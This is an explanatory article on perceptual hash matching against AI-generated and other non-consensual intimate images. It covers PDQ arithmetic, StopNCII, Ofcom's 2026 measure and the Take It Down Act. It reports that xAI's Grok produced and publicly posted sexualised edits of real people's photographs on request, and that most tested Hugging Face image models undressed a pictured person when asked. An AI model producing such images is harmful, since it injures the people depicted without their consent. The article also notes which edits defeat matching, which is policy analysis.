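# Hash matching and similarity search against AI-generated intimate images and other AI misuse

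## How content matching works

Online platforms use content matching to find copies of images and videos already known to be harmful. Software reduces each upload to a short fingerprint, or hash, and compares it with a hash list, a database of fingerprints of images that someone has judged or reported to be harmful. An image whose fingerprint is on such a list is called a known image. Content matching is best established for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or video of child sexual abuse, including realistic generated ones where the law treats them the same way.

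Regulators, including Britain's Ofcom, now want platforms to use the same technology against non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means sexual or nude images of a person, real or generated, made or shared without that person's consent. Generative AI has made such images easy to produce in bulk. Much of the dispute over matching is therefore about two questions that depend on how the comparison works: how far a list of old images can help against new ones, and whether anyone should run the comparison on private messages.

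### One image, reposted

Suppose someone uses an AI tool to make a nude image of a woman who never posed for one, and posts it on a social network. She finds it, saves a copy and turns to StopNCII, a service of the British online-safety charity SWGfL. StopNCII accepts generated images as well as photographs, provided the person depicted has the file. Software on her own phone or computer calculates the image's fingerprint and sends StopNCII only the fingerprint, not the image. StopNCII adds the fingerprint to its list and shares the list with participating platforms.

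A week later a stranger uploads a smaller, recompressed copy of the image to another platform. That platform's server calculates the copy's fingerprint and measures how much it differs from the fingerprints on the list. The platform has chosen a threshold, the largest difference that still counts as a match. The copy's fingerprint is within that threshold of one on the list, so the system flags the upload.

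The next step depends partly on where the listed hash came from. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) distinguish verified hashes from unverified ones. A hash is verified if somebody had determined, by the time it entered the database, that the picture was intimate image abuse. The woman's hash is unverified because nobody but her had looked at the picture. Under Ofcom's text, a moderator should review the content the first time an upload matches an unverified hash. The platform may then keep reviewing later matches or, if it has enough confidence in its system, take them down without further review.

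Ofcom also says platforms should analyse new uploads before users can see them, or as soon as practicable afterwards, and should check material already on the service within a reasonable time. Checking existing material matters in a case like this one because the image was circulating before anyone added it to a hash list.

### From picture to fingerprint

The simplest fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, which changes completely if one bit of the file changes. It finds only exact copies, with a negligible error rate, which severely limits its use for pictures shared online. Janis Dalins and two colleagues at the Australian Federal Police and Monash University tested Facebook's matching software on police evidence. Their report, Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, points out that images gain watermarks and text and change file format as people share them, sometimes because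 an offender wants that and sometimes because the sharing service does it to every file. Any of these changes defeats a cryptographic hash. Ofcom's draft falls back on cryptographic hashes only for video, and only where the available list supports nothing better.

A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes, compresses or lightly edits the image. Most perceptual hashing algorithms first normalise the image, usually by shrinking it and discarding colour, to remove trivial differences between copies. They then extract features, such as the pattern of light and dark, and turn them into a fixed-length string of bits or numbers.

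Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) gives a simplified example. The software converts a photograph to greyscale, shrinks it, divides it into a five-by-five grid and averages the brightness within each square. A square gets a 1 if it is brighter than the average of all the squares and a 0 if it is darker. Reading the squares row by row gives a string of 25 bits. The table compares Ofcom's string with two invented ones, one for a repost with a dark logo added in the lower right corner and one for an unrelated picture.

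| Picture | 25-bit hash | Bits that differ from the listed hash |
|---|---|---|
| Listed image | 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011 | 0 |
| Repost with a logo | 01000 01010 01010 01110 11010 | 2 |
| Unrelated picture | 00110 01100 00011 10110 01101 | 13 |

The last column gives the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ. The logo darkened two squares, which flipped two bits. The unrelated picture's hash differs in about half the positions, as two random strings would. With a threshold of 3, only the repost counts as a match.

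Under Ofcom's general rule, an upload *s* matches a hash list *D* if *D* contains some hash *h′* with *d(PH(s), h′) ≤ ε*, where *PH(s)* is the upload's perceptual hash, *d* is the distance between two hashes and *ε* is the threshold. A cryptographic hash fits the same rule with the threshold fixed at zero.

PhotoDNA and PDQ are perceptual hashes that come up often in the policy debate. Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find CSAM. It divides an image into squares and records roughly how strong the edges are in each. Microsoft licenses it to eligible organisations. Facebook, now Meta, developed PDQ and announced its release as open-source software in 2019. StopNCII, which SWGfL runs, began with PDQ and later added PhotoDNA because many large platforms already used it.

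Apple's NeuralHash extracts features with a neural network instead of a fixed formula. The network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images, and a further step reduces the embedding to 96 bits. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) uses the same approach with a newer network that produces 768 numbers per image, which are reduced to 96 and then to one bit each. Hashes of this kind tolerate some edits that disrupt fixed-formula hashes, such as a thin border, though how well they do so depends on the network's training data.

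### PDQ and the arithmetic of coincidence

The 25-bit example hash would be useless in practice. If the bits were random and independent, the hashes of two unrelated pictures would differ by 3 bits or fewer about once in 13,000 comparisons. Against a list of a million hashes, each innocent upload would produce about 78 false matches on average. Real systems need longer hashes, and PDQ uses 256 bits.

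*PDQ* (2026), the pkg.go.dev documentation for an independent version of the program, describes the steps that produce those bits. The software shrinks the image to at most 512 by 512 pixels, converts it to shades of grey, then blurs it and reduces it to 64 by 64. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the picture as a sum of wave patterns running from broad to fine. PDQ keeps a 16 by 16 block of the broadest waves, or 256 values, and turns each value into a 1 if it exceeds the block's median and a 0 otherwise. The broad waves carry the image's overall layout. Compression and shrinking mostly destroy fine detail, so the layout and most of the bits survive.

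Cole (2026), in *Similarity at scale*, an explainer from the technology cooperative Hypha, shows how edits change the hash of one picture. Heavy JPEG compression changed 2 of the 256 bits, shrinking by three quarters changed 10, random noise changed 14 and a crop of ten pixels changed 18. The hash of a different picture differed by 120 bits. All five numbers are even because splitting the values at the median gives each good-quality hash as many ones as zeros, so a copy that loses a one must gain one elsewhere.

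Meta recommends a distance threshold of 31 bits. If the hashes of two unrelated images are modeled as 256 coin tosses each, the distance between them averages 128 bits, with a standard deviation of 8 (the square root of 256 × ½ × ½). A distance of 31 is about twelve standard deviations below that average. On that assumption, the chance that two unrelated images fall within the threshold is about 1 in 10³⁷. A platform that compared a billion uploads a day with a list of ten million hashes would make 10¹⁶ comparisons a day, and would not expect an accidental match even over billions of years.

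The averages do hold for real photographs. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, compared each of a million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr with 50 others chosen at random, some 50 million pairs. The mean PDQ distance was exactly half the bits, and the standard deviation was a little over 8. Among 50 million pairs of true coin-toss strings, the closest pair should be about 84 bits apart, but the closest Flickr pair was 10 bits apart, well inside the threshold. One pair does not establish an error rate, and it may not be a mistake, since the researchers had removed only exact duplicate files and two near-identical shots of one scene could have remained. But the coin-toss figure cannot be used to estimate how often PDQ errs.

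Unrelated photographs can have similar hashes because people compose pictures in similar ways. They centre the subject, shoot against plain walls and put the sky at the top, and a hash of broad layout picks up those habits. *MONET* (2026), a paper on a large image collection for text-to-image models, shows this problem in pHash, the 64-bit predecessor of PDQ. Some unrelated pictures had hashes only one bit apart because they shared horizontal stripes, or because each showed one small object, such as a bee, a bird, a motocross rider or a coffee mug, on a uniform background. PDQ should separate unrelated pictures better than this because its hashes have 256 bits.

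PDQ shows the same tendency faintly. Dalins and colleagues averaged each of the 256 bits over several collections and found peaks where the averages should have been about equal, most clearly in the police collection of child abuse images. They suggest that images in a genre share common compositions, as passport photographs do. Intimate images are also a genre, so a platform searching for them will be comparing pictures that are more alike than random Flickr photos. PDQ has one safeguard against the worst cases, a quality score from 0 to 100 that is low for tiny or nearly featureless pictures. Meta recommends discarding any hash that scores 49 or less.

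### Two errors and one dial

A matching system can make two kinds of error. A false match, or false positive, pairs two different images. A missed match, or false negative, is a copy of a known image that the system fails to flag. Two ratios summarize performance. Precision is the share of flagged items that are copies of listed images, and recall is the share of all the copies on the service that the system flags.

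A hypothetical platform receives ten million uploads in a week, of which 1,000 are copies of listed images. With a strict threshold, the system flags 700 of the copies and 10 unrelated pictures, which gives a precision of 98.6% and a recall of 70%. With a looser threshold, it flags 900 copies and 600 unrelated pictures, so recall rises to 90% and precision drops to 60%. The system still wrongly flags only about six uploads in every 100,000, but when copies are rare, even a tiny error rate can fill much of the review queue with unrelated pictures.

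Raising the threshold catches more heavily edited copies, but it also matches unrelated images whose hashes happen to be close. Dalins and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested cropped images. PDQ struggles with crops and rotations, and its designers offer a partial remedy, which is to calculate extra hashes for the rotated and mirrored versions of each picture. Even with the extra hashes, the nearest match for a cropped copy was about 57 bits away on average. To catch such copies, a platform would have to set its threshold near 60, about double the recommended value, and make several comparisons for each picture instead of one. Both changes add false matches. A longer or better hash can improve the trade-off, but for any given hash, a higher threshold means fewer missed copies and more false matches.

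Choosing the balance between precision and recall is a judgement about harm, which Ofcom leaves to the platforms. In its draft, Ofcom asks them to weigh the risk of intimate image abuse on their service, the proportion of detected content that is falsely matched, and how well their procedures catch such mistakes. They should keep a written record of their decision and review it at least every six months. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) adds that a platform that tunes for recall or relies on unverified hashes will probably need more people checking the results.

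Precision is much easier to measure than recall. A platform can estimate precision by reviewing a sample of what its system flagged. To measure recall, it has to find copies the system missed, and Ofcom's guidance mentions user reports, complaints and sampling of undetected content as ways to do this. A platform that never looks for missed copies can report high precision without knowing what it is missing.

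### Seen before, or new

Hash matching checks whether an image is the same as, or very similar to, one already on a list. It does not determine what the image shows. Ofcom's overview illustrates this with hamburgers: two very different pictures of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar pictures of different hamburgers may. The people who add images to the list decide which ones are abusive. A classifier, by contrast, is a model that estimates from the image itself whether it shows, say, nudity, so it can flag a picture that nobody has reported. But it may mistake a medical photograph for pornography, and it cannot tell from the pixels whether the person depicted consented. A match with a hash that a victim submitted does indicate a lack of consent, because the victim reported it.

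Generated images fall into three cases, and matching helps to a very different degree in each.

The case of the woman described above is a repost of a generated image that is already listed. Matching works as well here as it does for any photograph, because the fingerprint records the layout of light and dark, not whether a camera or a model produced the image.

Edited photographs of real people are harder to match. Someone takes an ordinary picture, often from the victim's own social media account, and uses an AI tool to undress the person in it. The original was harmless and is on no list. Listing its hash might catch the fake, since an edit that keeps the pose, background and framing may leave much of a layout-based hash unchanged, but it could also block the victim's own innocent picture. Matching becomes useful only after somebody has found and hashed the edited version, and by then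 the same photograph may have been used to make a dozen others, some different enough to need their own hashes. The numbers can be very large. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok produced 3 million sexualised images of adults and children in late 2025, within days of the social network X adding Grok's image editing to its main interface.

A newly generated image, made from a text description or by a model trained on images of a person's face, has no source photograph or earlier copy that could be on a hash list, so no sensible threshold will produce a match. Until someone reports the image and its hash goes on a list, only a classifier or a person can detect it.

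### On the server or on the device

In the policy argument, where the comparison runs matters as much as how it runs. In server-side matching, the company's computers receive the user's file in readable form, calculate its hash and search the list. The hash function, the threshold and the list all stay with the company. Ofcom's draft measure applies to content that users communicate publicly, and ordinary posts on a social network reach the server in readable form.

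On an end-to-end encrypted service, only the sender and the recipient can read a message. The company in between carries scrambled data, whose hash can't be used to identify the picture inside. To match images on such a service, the check has to run on the user's own device before the app encrypts the message, which is called client-side scanning. The device may hold the hash list itself, in some protected form, or calculate the hash and leave the comparison to a server. Apple's 2021 plan for checking photographs on their way to its cloud storage split the work between the two. Hashes and thresholds work the same way as on a server, but part of the system now sits on hardware that belongs to the person it checks. Ofcom's overview notes that an attacker may be able to extract the hash function, or parts of the list, from software on a device, and that attacks are considerably harder to counter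 there than on a server.

Under British law, however, a post on an encrypted service may still count as public. Some organisations told Ofcom that anything on such a service should count as private communication, but Ofcom disagreed in *Service design and user choice* that this is always so. Whether the company could then scan a public post is a separate question of technical feasibility.

StopNCII differs from client-side scanning, although both calculate hashes on a personal device. The victim chooses to run StopNCII, and it processes only the pictures she selects. It adds their hashes to a list, and platforms do the matching later, when someone else uploads a copy.

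## The case for requiring platforms to match

Victim-support groups and regulators argue for compulsory matching because intimate images get reposted. Anyone who sees an image can save it and upload it elsewhere, so removing one copy doesn't prevent others from appearing. Without matching, victims have to find each copy themselves and report it to the company hosting it.

SWGfL's Revenge Porn Helpline asks sites to take down images on victims' behalf. According to the charity's *Preventing and Responding to Intimate Image Abuse*, 94% of the content the helpline reported in 2025 came down, but staff had to report 20,841 images that year, a third more than the 15,518 in 2024. Better publicity may explain some of that growth. In its *Explanatory memorandum* (2026), Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) told Parliament that complaints systems could not deal with the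 harm on their own, even if companies responded properly to every complaint.

A hash list moves the repeated work from the victim to the platforms, because she has to submit a hash only once. Blocking a copy at upload also stops it before anyone else sees it. Refuge, Britain's largest specialist domestic abuse charity, emphasizes the harm of delay: "Every minute NCII is left online, it is causing harm." The picture can stay on the victim's device, so she does not have to show it to a stranger to get protection. Supporters of this design expect that far fewer people would come forward if they had to hand over the image.

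Willing platforms can do all of this without a law, but a list protects a victim only on the sites that check it, and platforms have been slow to join. StopNCII opened in December 2021 and had 15 partner platforms in the second half of 2025. The work involved is a poor explanation for the slow uptake. Keily Blair, chief executive of the subscription site OnlyFans, told a parliamentary committee that connecting to StopNCII took about 80 hours of engineering time and that maintenance takes four or five hours a month. A site whose visitors come looking for stolen images has little commercial reason to do even that much work.

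### StopNCII step by step

StopNCII takes cases only from the person in the picture. According to the service's home page, SWGfL's *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*, that person must be nude, semi-nude or engaged in a sexual act in the image. They must also have been at least 18 when the image was made, be over 18 now, and still have the file.

According to *How StopNCII.org Works*, a person who submits hashes gets a case number and a PIN, which let her check the case or withdraw the hashes later. StopNCII cannot restore either if she loses them. When a participating platform finds a match, the company first decides whether the image breaks its own policy on intimate images, so a match does not guarantee removal. Companies that join later also receive the existing hashes, so more platforms can match an old submission as the network grows.

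According to *StopNCII.org*, a guide for victims by the law firm Veridian Legal, the service uses MD5 for videos. MD5 is a cryptographic hash, so the service would miss a trimmed or recompressed copy.

People whose images date from before they turned 18 need a different service, Take It Down. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of child abuse material, runs it, and it works in much the same way (NCMEC, 2026). Eligibility depends on the person's age in the image, so a 30-year-old woman with a picture from when she was 16 would use Take It Down.

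By the end of August 2025, people had opened 743,449 cases with StopNCII and created 1,850,816 hashes. In November, the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) gave totals of 2 million images and more than 785,000 cases. The number of images had nearly doubled in a year. Bluesky, F2F.com and SafetyKit were the newest partners. Microsoft's Bing and Google Search also use the hashes to keep matching images out of their results.

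StopNCII's condition that the victim still has the file matters most for deepfakes. Someone who took an intimate photograph of herself usually has the original, but a deepfake victim has no file to hash unless she finds the fake and saves it. If a friend tells her that one is circulating in a group she can't enter, StopNCII can't help her yet.

### What Ofcom asks of platforms

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to take proportionate steps against illegal content, and Ofcom's codes of practice describe steps that will satisfy this duty. In May 2026 Ofcom added hash matching for intimate images to the codes as measure ICU C14. It had consulted on a larger package in June 2025 and sped up this measure after the Prime Minister promised in February 2026 to act quickly.

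The measure is formally a recommendation. A company that follows all the relevant measures in the code counts in law as having met its duty. A company may choose another method, but it must keep a record and explain how the method meets the duty, and a court must take the code into account where it is relevant. In September, Ofcom (2026) told companies without hash matching that they must prove they curb the spread of these images by "other equally effective means". Companies that fail in their legal duties risk fines of up to 10% of global annual revenue. The recommendation is therefore close to a requirement for any company that has no ready alternative.

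ICU C14 applies to some services where users can post or share pictures or videos, depending on the service's type and assessed risk of intimate image abuse.

| Service | Risk level at which the measure applies |
|---|---|
| Sites mainly for pornography, of any size | High |
| File-storage and file-sharing services, of any size | High |
| Other services with more than 700,000 monthly UK users | High |
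| Services in Ofcom's "large" category | Medium or high |

Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* contain a matching measure for pictures in search results. It applies to large general search engines whatever their assessed risk.

On user-to-user services, the measure excludes private messages and applies only where matching is technically feasible. Victim-support groups largely accept perceptual matching itself but object to the feasibility wording. The company decides whether matching is feasible on its own service, and if it decides that it isn't, it can keep its legal protection without doing anything else instead.

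The platform should use perceptual matching for photographs. Its hash list must cover a significant number of original items, be updated regularly and be secure against tampering. In its *Statement* (2026), Ofcom asks for a database "equivalent to or better than" StopNCII's.

Some of Ofcom's safeguards are more careful than summaries of them suggest. Besides reviewing precision and recall every six months, Ofcom asks platforms to have a moderator check the first match with an unverified hash, and to repeat this check whenever they change their matching configuration. This is sensible because a looser threshold can match a hash to pictures that it would not have matched before.

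If a platform determines that a hash is not of intimate image abuse, it should take reasonable steps to have the hash removed from every database it uses. But an innocent picture among the matches does not prove that the hash is wrong. The system may have flagged a holiday photograph because its layout resembles that of a real abuse image, and deleting the hash would then remove the victim's protection. So under perceptual matching, a platform that relies on the matched picture alone may treat the entry as wrong only if it reasonably believes that the picture's hash and the database hash are exactly the same. It may also act if it has seen the image behind the database hash or has other reasonable grounds.

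The measure came into force on 30 September 2026. Three weeks earlier, Ofcom had opened a compliance programme focused on pornography sites and instant-messaging services. ICU C14 applies only to the parts of a messaging app that count as public. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026), updated on 26 October, reports that Ofcom had contacted 25 services it considers high-risk. Several were connecting to StopNCII, and several had blocked visitors from the UK instead. Ofcom had also opened investigations into the providers of two pornography services, which it declined to name because of the nature of the sites. It had announced no findings in either case.

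The blocks stop British users from easily reaching those sites, which is most of what a British regulator can hope for, but the images stay up for everyone else. The blocks may also make it harder for victims in Britain to check whether their images are still there.

### The Take It Down Act

Under American law, removal starts with a victim's request. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, whether they are real photographs or "digital forgeries" made or altered with AI. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to run a process for removal requests. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection regulator, enforces this requirement. The Act is separate from NCMEC's service of the same name.

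A valid request needs a signature, a brief statement of good-faith belief that the image is non-consensual, contact details and enough information for the platform to find the image. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it. In letters to platforms in May 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency considers messaging and gaming services covered, and he told companies to accept requests from people who have no account. Each violation can cost a platform $53,088. Britain is also moving to a 48-hour limit, and Ofcom has promised to consult by the end of 2026 on how its codes should reflect it.

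Within the same 48 hours, platforms must also remove "known identical copies" of the reported image and make reasonable efforts to find them. Ferguson interprets this to mean that platforms must find duplicates themselves and victims need not report them, although the word "known" could be read as excusing platforms from looking.

It is harder to say whether a resized copy is "identical". Read literally, the word covers only files that match bit for bit, and a platform could meet its duty with cryptographic hashes. The provision would then have little effect, because sharing services often change files as people upload them. Read more loosely, the word refers to the picture, so a smaller copy would count. Ferguson's letter does not define the term, but it mentions "duplicate photos or videos", which fits the looser reading better.

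Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, lists "reasonable efforts" among the points that remain unclear. It advises platforms to consider whether their tools are good enough, and mentions perceptual hashing as a way to detect altered copies. A resized copy is among the easiest for such a tool to find, and the one in Cole's example fell well within Meta's recommended threshold. An FTC lawyer could therefore argue that a platform that ignores free and widely used software has not made a reasonable effort. The platform's lawyer would answer that "reasonable efforts" governs how hard the company must look, and does not make a different file identical. The looser reading seems better when only the size or format has changed, because otherwise the platform's own processing would determine whether the victim has a remedy. That reading is harder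 to defend for a crop, and it fails for a new fake made from the same photograph.

The duty also covers only copies the platform already hosts, which it must find within 48 hours of a valid request. For later uploads, Ferguson only asks companies to "consider" hashing so that removed images do not reappear. He also suggests that they share hashes with NCMEC for images of minors and with StopNCII for images of adults. A platform can decline both and still comply, and then the victim has to send a new request for each repost. The UK measure calls for screening new uploads from the start, without a request, though only for public content on the services in the table.

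So far the FTC has mostly sent letters. On 11 May 2026 Ferguson reminded companies including Meta, Alphabet, Reddit, TikTok and X of the deadline. When the deadline arrived, the FTC opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to act on requests or have no process for them. The next day it warned a dozen unnamed companies about apparent failures to comply, though Orrick notes that the warnings were not formal determinations. Federal prosecutors in New York announced two arrests under the Act's criminal provisions, which apply to people who post images, not to platforms. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still asked victims to report missed deadlines.

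### Who has to find the first copy

Some survivors say that these rules still leave them to find the images themselves. For *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*, STV News interviewed Zoe Watts and Amanda Stanhope in May 2026. Their former partners raped them while they were unconscious, and both women say the men recorded the abuse without their knowledge. Watts called the British measure a start, but said "it doesn't cover women that have experienced a drug facilitated rape". She and Stanhope are in touch with many women who realise only later what happened to them and then feel they have to search the internet for pictures of themselves. Stanhope doubted that sites would remove such material voluntarily, because people are searching for it.

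Jess Smith, Ofcom's principal for online safety, replied that a victim now needs to report an image only once. StopNCII can pass the hash to every site in scope, so victims "don't have to do the work of trawling the internet".

Her answer deals well with reposts when the victim has the picture, but Ofcom recommends StopNCII without requiring it. A large platform may use its own database if that is at least as good, and a hash the victim gave to StopNCII may not be in it. A single report therefore works fully only if all platforms use StopNCII or exchange their hashes. SWGfL wants platforms to exchange hashes, and has been developing a clearing centre through which victim-support organisations could automate their reports.

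Watts, however, was describing the search for a first copy. A woman whose partner filmed her while she was unconscious, or whose colleague made a deepfake of her, has no file on her phone. She cannot use StopNCII until she finds the image, although Smith said victims would be spared that search. The American process has a similar gap, because a request must help the platform locate the image.

ICU C14 contains a partial remedy, which Smith did not mention in the interview. When a platform becomes aware of an abusive image that is not in any of its databases, it should take reasonable steps to have the hash added to each of them. The platform can learn of the image from anyone, including a moderator, another user or the police, so the victim need not have seen it or even know that it exists. The hash is also verified, because somebody at the platform has judged the content, and other services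 can act on it with more confidence. How much this helps depends on whether the sites that attract these images look for them. In May, before the measure took effect, Ofcom was asked about the millions of abusive images still online and conceded that companies' compliance was "not where we would want it to be". The October investigations are an early sign of how Ofcom will deal with such sites.

### How good the evidence is

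In its May statement, Ofcom said the evidence suggests that hash matching is effective at detecting intimate images shared without consent. It also expected wider use to help reduce the amount of abuse that people share and see. The claim about detection has much better support than the claim about reducing abuse.

StopNCII counts a true positive when a partner platform finds a match and confirms that the content breaks the rules. It had registered 37,772 of these by August 2025, about one for every 49 hashes on the list at the time. This low ratio is a poor measure of how well matching works. StopNCII invites people to submit images that someone is only threatening to share, and an image that is never posted cannot produce a match. A hash may also produce several matches, or none if every copy is on a site outside the scheme. The total also depends on platforms reporting their matches to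 StopNCII. OnlyFans, for example, built its reporting link as a separate and more complicated second phase.

Microsoft began using StopNCII's hashes in Bing in March 2024, and by that August it had acted on 268,899 images. That is seven times the number of true positives StopNCII had recorded from all its partners a year later, so the two counts can't be measuring the same thing. Microsoft may be counting every copy it keeps out of search results, while StopNCII counts confirmed reports from its partners. Both figures are evidence that listed images turn up again and that matching finds them, in numbers no helpline could handle by hand. It would be unwise to add them together or to compute a success rate from either.

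To show that matching reduces abuse, someone would have to measure how often copies of listed images appeared on a service before and after it introduced matching, including copies the software missed. They would also have to check whether the people posting them had moved to other sites. DSIT gave Parliament no such comparison. In its memorandum, it concedes "a lack of robust quantitative evidence" on the effects of the measures and explains that Ofcom instead gave significant weight to the harm that victims suffer.

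SWGfL's chief executive, David Wright, often cites an estimate that more than 369,000 women in the UK experience this abuse each year. This number is also uncertain, because it is a projection made by multiplying two percentages from separate sources: the share of women who suffer gender-based violence in a year (8.3%) and the share of those cases that involve intimate images (17%). An error in either percentage produces a proportional error in the estimate. The helpline's 94% removal rate is not evidence about matching, because it measures how sites respond when staff ask them to take something down.

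The case for a requirement rests largely on how matching works and what it costs. A perceptual hash will nearly always catch a lightly compressed or resized repost, and Ofcom estimates annual maintenance at £5,000 to £88,000 per service. With costs that low and harm that severe, a regulator can judge the measure proportionate without a precise effect size. The arguments against a requirement are that matching takes up moderators' time, produces some wrong matches, and misses abusive images that are not on any list.

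More evidence should come from Ofcom, which has a legal duty to keep the codes under review. It collected submissions until 6 November 2026 on how women's and girls' experiences online have changed, and will publish a report on the industry's progress in the summer of 2027. Ofcom says it will consider recommending that the government strengthen the Act if companies have done too little.

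## The case that lists of known images come too late

A hash list contains only images that somebody has already found, so matching can't stop the first posting of a new one. People who think regulators rely too heavily on lists begin with this limit. An image generator can make a different picture for every request, in seconds and at almost no cost. If most generated images are new when someone posts them, matching will miss most of them. Regulators would then do more good by focusing on the image tool, the app store that offers it, the company that hosts the site, and the services that handle its advertising and payments.

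A list of known images usually cannot catch an image the first time it is posted, because the image is not yet on the list. There is one small exception: a victim who has the file can submit its hash to StopNCII before anyone posts it. There is much less evidence on whether most generated images are new than there is that generators produce a great many of them.

Few of the people who make this argument want platforms to stop matching, and the disagreement is mostly about priorities. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images and gets them removed, runs a hash list. But its chief executive, Kerry Smith, argues in IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) that developers should build new tools with safety in mind from the start, and that the government should step in if they won't.

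### Two hundred postings

If people post one fake image 200 times and its hash reaches the list after the 20th posting, platforms can use the hash to block up to 180 postings. If people instead post 200 different fakes once each, platforms can block none this way, because each hash is listed after the image's only posting. In general, platforms can block at most *n* − *k* postings of an image that is posted *n* times and listed after the *k*th, and a service's total is the sum over all its images.

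| What people post | Postings a list could block |
|---|---|
| One image 200 times, listed after the 20th | 180 |
| One image 200 times, listed after the 150th | 50 |
| 40 images five times each, each listed after its second posting | 120 |
| One image 100 times, listed after the 20th, and 100 others once each | 80 |
| 200 images once each | 0 |

These are upper limits. With a recall of 70%, the 180 in the first row falls to 126, and to 63 if half of the later postings also go to sites that don't check the list.

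Delay can weaken a hash list as much as variety can. Suppose an image is posted 200 times in all, with half of the remaining postings happening every two days. If its hash reaches the list after 12 hours, about 168 postings are still to come. After 48 hours, 100 are left, and after two weeks, fewer than two.

### Grok's images on X

In December 2025 xAI gave its chatbot Grok the ability to edit images on X. A user could reply to somebody's photograph and ask Grok to change her clothes, and the result would appear in the same public thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that making a fake used to take several separate steps: finding a tool, getting a photograph, generating the image in private and posting it somewhere else. Grok combined these steps into one request. Checking users' uploads would not have caught the edited images, because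 the platform's own chatbot posted them.

The British journalist Daisy Dixon found sexualised images of herself on X that month. According to UN News (2026), X took days to geoblock the function while the abuse kept spreading. The European Commission opened a formal investigation into X early in 2026. The Berkman Klein Center cites an estimate that Grok made 3 million sexualised images, but the estimate doesn't cover how many of them people copied.

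Fontana and colleagues collected their data after the scandal. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, ten accounts they had set up visited Grok's public replies page at random times and collected about 2 million conversations. Grok had produced an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the pictures for 50,041. A vision-language model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualised image of a real person and got one. A human annotator reviewed all of these and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with retrievable pictures. The share is 2.94% without the 57 requests in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Such images appeared throughout the five weeks, and on one day they made up slightly more than 6% of the images. Because the researchers capped their sample, these figures don't show the total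 number of images.

The annotator rejected 42% of what the model flagged, which suggests that classifiers cannot simply take over where lists fail.

Much of what Fontana and colleagues found fits the coverage argument. Users made small edits, and three-quarters of the conversations combined two or more kinds of change. One user, unhappy with a first result, told Grok to put the woman in a different position. Each edit produces a new image, and a change of pose may well move the perceptual hash past the matching threshold. The most common request was for more revealing clothes (60% of conversations), ahead of removing clothes or adding nudity (42%). Some of the resulting images would probably not be explicit enough for StopNCII, so the victim couldn't list them even if she had the files.

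In the same data, the 1,526 cases came from 839 users, but 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56% of them, and the nine busiest for 20%, or about 34 each. Suspending those nine accounts early on, which requires no hashes, might have prevented up to a fifth of the cases in the sample, unless their owners had come back under new names.

### A week of requests on Hugging Face

Grok's users asked for these images in public. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) examines what people ask for when they think no other person will see the request. Bouchaud and Semenzin did the study for AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates technology platforms. They studied Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and small demonstrations, called Spaces, that anyone can run in a browser.

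The researchers first checked the safeguards. On 25 June 2026 they gathered up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. About 3% of these checked their output, and none checked users' prompts or uploaded pictures. The researchers then gave an AI-generated picture of a person to the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces and asked for a topless version. Seven of the nine models produced one.

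The researchers then set up their own fake image-editing Spaces. They saved the prompts and returned an error message to every request. In a week they collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A vision-language model classified them, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. Sexual requests made up 73%. Of these, 83% (about 655 requests) asked the tool to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 95% of the targets were women. Around 50 of the sexual requests targeted a child. Only 3.6% of requests involved recognisable people.

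The 73% is doubtful as a lower bound, although Bouchaud and Semenzin call it one because they had not marketed their Spaces for sexual content. A free tool may attract people whom stricter tools have turned away, and someone who gets an error may reword the prompt and try again, which would count as another submission. The researchers deliberately logged no accounts or addresses, so they don't know how many people made the 1,081 submissions. They also don't know how many of the pictures showed real people.

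The experiment is good evidence that people use such tools to undress ordinary women, each from her own photograph, which is close to the bottom row of the table above. It is weaker evidence about matching, because some of these users may have meant to keep the images to themselves, in which case no platform would have had anything to match.

### What the Internet Watch Foundation counted

Headlines about AI-generated child abuse images tend to quote enormous percentage increases, sometimes based on small counts. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports a 26,385% rise in AI-generated videos, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. The Japan Times (2025) reported a 400% rise, from 42 webpages in the first half of 2024 to 210 in the first half of 2025. According to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, reports containing realistic generated images rose by 154%, from 193 to 491.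 The broadest count, in IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), grew least, rising 14% to 8,029 realistic images and videos in 2025.

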